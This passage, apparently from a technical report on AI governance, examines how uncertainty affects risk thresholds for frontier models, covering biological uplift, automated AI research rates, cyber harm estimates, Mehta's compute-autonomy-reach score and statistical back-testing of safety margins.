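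For biological weapons, the proposal errs on the side of caution. Experts would estimate how much an AI model improves an attacker's chances at each step, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the results was above a set factor, such as two, so a 10% chance of exceeding that factor would be enough. Nobody can use this rule yet, because the expert estimates for the hardest steps don't exist. Nobody can check the simulation against real outcomes either, because there have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times.

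For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues use single figures with no margin of error. A company crosses the threshold if its models improve at least five times as fast as its earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate a rate of 2.66 times the trend for Mythos Preview, using scores on a combined index of benchmarks. If we assume, for illustration, that each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the ratio is uncertain by about 25%. An error of that size hardly matters at 2.66, but a company measured at 4.5 would pass despite having about a one in three chance of really being over the threshold.

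A reviewer can stop worrying about precision when the likely errors in an estimate would not change whether it exceeds the limit. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion a year in extra cyber harm, against a reference limit of $1 billion. Their estimate scales with a figure for global cybercrime damage that has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The harm from public access exceeds the limit throughout that range. If access is restricted to vetted users, whether the harm exceeds the limit depends on where in the range the true figure falls, so the errors need much closer attention.

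Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. He proposes a score for AI systems that companies use internally:

score = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. In Mehta's invented example, a model has 3 × 10^26 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these higher values, which roughly double the score to 6.4 × 10^25 and put the model in the strictest tier.

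Taking both upper ends adds the errors instead of pooling them. Pooling them by root-sum-of-squares on a log scale would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is still in the strictest tier. A developer who wants a lower score has to disclose more, whereas a developer under the cyber rule gains nothing by running more tests than required.

Testing also affects the result. Mehta weights each hour of red-teaming by the testers' independence and their access to the model. The developer in the example has 1,680 hours, but most come from its own staff, and only 588 count towards a minimum of 1,000. It must therefore isolate the model from other systems, stop adding users and arrange an independent evaluation.

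All of Mehta's limits are illustrative, and he gives no probability for the intervals. Because his scales are relative, when one company releases a more autonomous system, every other model's autonomy score falls even though none of them has become safer. Mehta anticipates the objection that his scheme could borrow the appearance of rigour from banking without the conditions that make bank rules work. He also expects developers to game the scores, so he proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits.

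### Back-testing

Back-testing shows whether a margin has held as often as it was meant to. For each past release, the developer adds the margin to the estimate made at the time and checks whether the true value was higher than the sum. Releases far below the limit count too, because the test is whether the error exceeded the margin. If the margin was meant to hold 95% of the time, the error should exceed it in about one release in 20.

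Suppose a developer releases a model every month for three years. The table shows what the developer can learn from 36 independent releases. The third column gives the number of exceedances that would occur no more than about 5% of the time if the promise were true.

| Promised coverage | Expected exceedances | Number that casts doubt on the promise | Chance of seeing it if the margin fails twice as often as promised | Chance if it fails ten times as often |
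|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.8 | 5 | 29% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 0.36 | 2 | 16% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 0.036 | 1 | 7% | 30% |

A margin meant to hold 99.9% of the time that actually fails 1% of the time still has a 70% chance of no exceedances in 36 releases. After 36 releases without an exceedance, the developer can be 95% confident only that the margin holds at least 92% of the time. Confirming 99.9% with the same confidence would take 2,995 clean results, the same number as Wilks's method requires, or about 250 years of monthly releases. A single exceedance is much more informative, because a margin that held 99.9% of the time would have only a 3.5% chance of at least one in 36 releases.

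In practice the record will be weaker than this. Developers rarely learn a system's true ability, so they have to use the result of a later, more thorough test instead. If both tests have the same fault, the exceedance will not show up. Releases that share tasks, tools and forecasts are not independent, so 36 of them may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent releases. If the developer changes how it sets the margin, it has to recalculate what the new method would have given for past releases, using only what it knew before each one.

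The developer can learn more from a short record by testing the standard deviation instead of the tail. It subtracts the predicted bias from each past error and divides the result by the standard deviation it predicted at the time. These ratios should have a standard deviation of about 1. If the errors are normal and independent, 36 releases are enough to measure that standard deviation to within about 23%, so a developer whose predicted standard deviations were a third too small would probably find out.

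The far tail would still be an assumption, but the developer can show how much of the margin depends on it. In the running example, a good record could support the margin of 3.34 doublings for a 95% target. Raising the target to 99.9% adds 1.61 doublings if the errors are normal, or 3.14 if the elicitation error follows the heavier-tailed t-distribution. A record of 36 releases could not show which is right.
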